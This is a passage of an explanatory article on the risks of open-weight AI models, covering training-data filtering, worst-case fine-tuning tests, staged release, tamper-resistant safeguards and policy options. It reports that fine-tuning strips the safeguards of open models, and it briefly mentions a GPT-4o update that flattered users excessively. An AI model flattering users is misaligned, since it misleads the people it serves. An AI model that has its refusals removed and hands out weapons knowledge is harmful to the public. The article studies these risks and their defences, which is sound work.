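Developers have their best opportunity to act before they publish a model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an April update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, the company went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for some dangers. Removing a model's refusals gives users access to what it learned in training, so a model that learned little about making biological weapons is less useful for making them. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted learning the missing information when fine-tuned on up to 300 million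 tokens of text about these threats, 30 times as much as the fine-tuning in the EU example. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities.

The filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a user with a search tool or a stolen manual could supply what training had left out.

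Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which filtering didn't work on gpt-oss, and suspect success depends on details developers rarely publish, such as how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for behaviour such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. It may never suit cybersecurity, because a model needs to understand attacks to help defenders.

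Filtering training data would do little to prevent the most common uses of altered models. A language model can't write good fiction without learning about violence and sex, and a fraudulent email resembles an honest one. Developers of image models can leave nudity out of the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Many users disliked the result and kept using the older version, which was still available.

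Developers can also alter their own models before release to see how dangerous others could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The altered model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. The altered model was slightly better than other open models at some biology tasks. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the weights.

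This is a much more realistic test than checking whether the intact model refuses, because developers should assume that the refusals will disappear and test what the model can do without them. The result can go out of date, though, because people will keep finding better ways to train and use the same weights for years. OpenAI also judged its own product, and an outside laboratory would have had less reason to want a favourable answer. If developers compare each new model only with existing open ones, a series of slightly more dangerous releases could also add up to a large increase in danger, even though no single release looks alarming.

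A staged release gives a developer more time to learn how people misuse a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. The company might first offer the model through its own servers for a few months. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting with the smallest, and published the largest only after looking for signs of misuse. The weights need to stay on the company's servers during the early stages because they can leak, as LLaMA's did.

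Delaying a model's release for download has a commercial cost when competitors publish immediately. Developers also won't find every problem during the delay, because people who plan to misuse the model may avoid a service that records their requests and wait for the download.

Researchers are also trying to train safeguards that resist removal, but the results so far are discouraging. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that all 21 leading open-weight models tested by a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, could be altered to bypass their safeguards. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

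Making safeguards more expensive to remove offers less protection when people share the altered models. Suppose removal costs $200 and the altered model gets 5,000 downloads, in line with Sokhansanj's figures. That is 4 cents per download. If tamper resistance raised the cost a hundredfold, to $20,000, it would still be only $4 per download. Few hobbyists would spend $20,000, so the number of altered models would probably fall sharply, but a single company or wealthy enthusiast could still pay for one that everyone else could download.

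### What should governments do next?

Some people want governments to restrict the release of the most capable models. Only a few companies can train such models, and regulating those companies is far easier than regulating thousands of modifiers. Nobody can recall the weights after they are released. Before a release, a government could require outside tests of altered versions of the model, and block the release if it would help someone make a biological weapon. Almost all open models would be unaffected.

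Other developers catch up quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four months. Casper and colleagues, relying on older estimates, had put the gap at 6 to 12 months. A country that restricts its own companies may therefore gain little time, especially as most new language-model derivatives already start from Chinese models. The restriction would have a lasting effect only if at least the United States and China agreed to it.

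Governments can still make use of a four-month gap between closed and open models if they treat the best closed models as a warning. When tests find a dangerous ability in a closed model, an open model with a similar ability may be about four months away. Legislation rarely moves that fast. The UK's offence for child abuse image generators had no effect for at least four months after Parliament approved it, and the EU's ban began to apply just over four months after its publication. The four-month estimate also describes models in general, so the gap for a particular ability could be longer or shorter.

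Regulating hosts and tools would not require a global agreement on releases. A few platforms provide most of the convenient access, and governments can enforce rules against them because they have offices, employees and bank accounts. This approach works best for image tools, where lawmakers can define the forbidden output precisely and hosted services can filter it. It is less suited to language models, because hospitals, universities and translators use the same platforms and programs. Strict liability might lead hosts to delete anything with a suspicious name, while the people who most want an altered model get it elsewhere.

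Others would punish harmful use and leave models alone. This would not restrict the many people who use altered models for fiction, security work or curiosity, and most of the necessary laws already exist. But punishment comes only after the harm, which in the case of a pandemic it could not make up for. It can deter a fraudster who expects to get caught, but not a person who plans to die in an attack. Models run on a person's own computer also leave police little evidence, so a woman whose classmate makes fake nudes of her may never find out who did it.

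Finally, many researchers would keep weights open and strengthen society's defences. Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor who worked on the Waterloo study, told the University of Waterloo that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability", even though her team had just shown how easily people can alter them. Her colleague Saad Hossain wants governments to assess models more rigorously before using them in public services. Supporters of openness add that if altered models will exist anyway, money is better spent on fixing software, screening orders for dangerous DNA and helping banks recognise fraud. These measures also work against criminals who use closed models or no AI at all.

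Relying on defences leaves gaps because organisations adopt them at different speeds. A large bank can update its fraud detection within weeks, while a small hospital may run the same vulnerable software for years, far longer than open models take to match closed ones. Some harms also have no good defence. Better software can't protect someone's reputation from a convincing fake, so victims of image abuse will need enforceable rules for tools and hosts even in a country that keeps its language models completely open.
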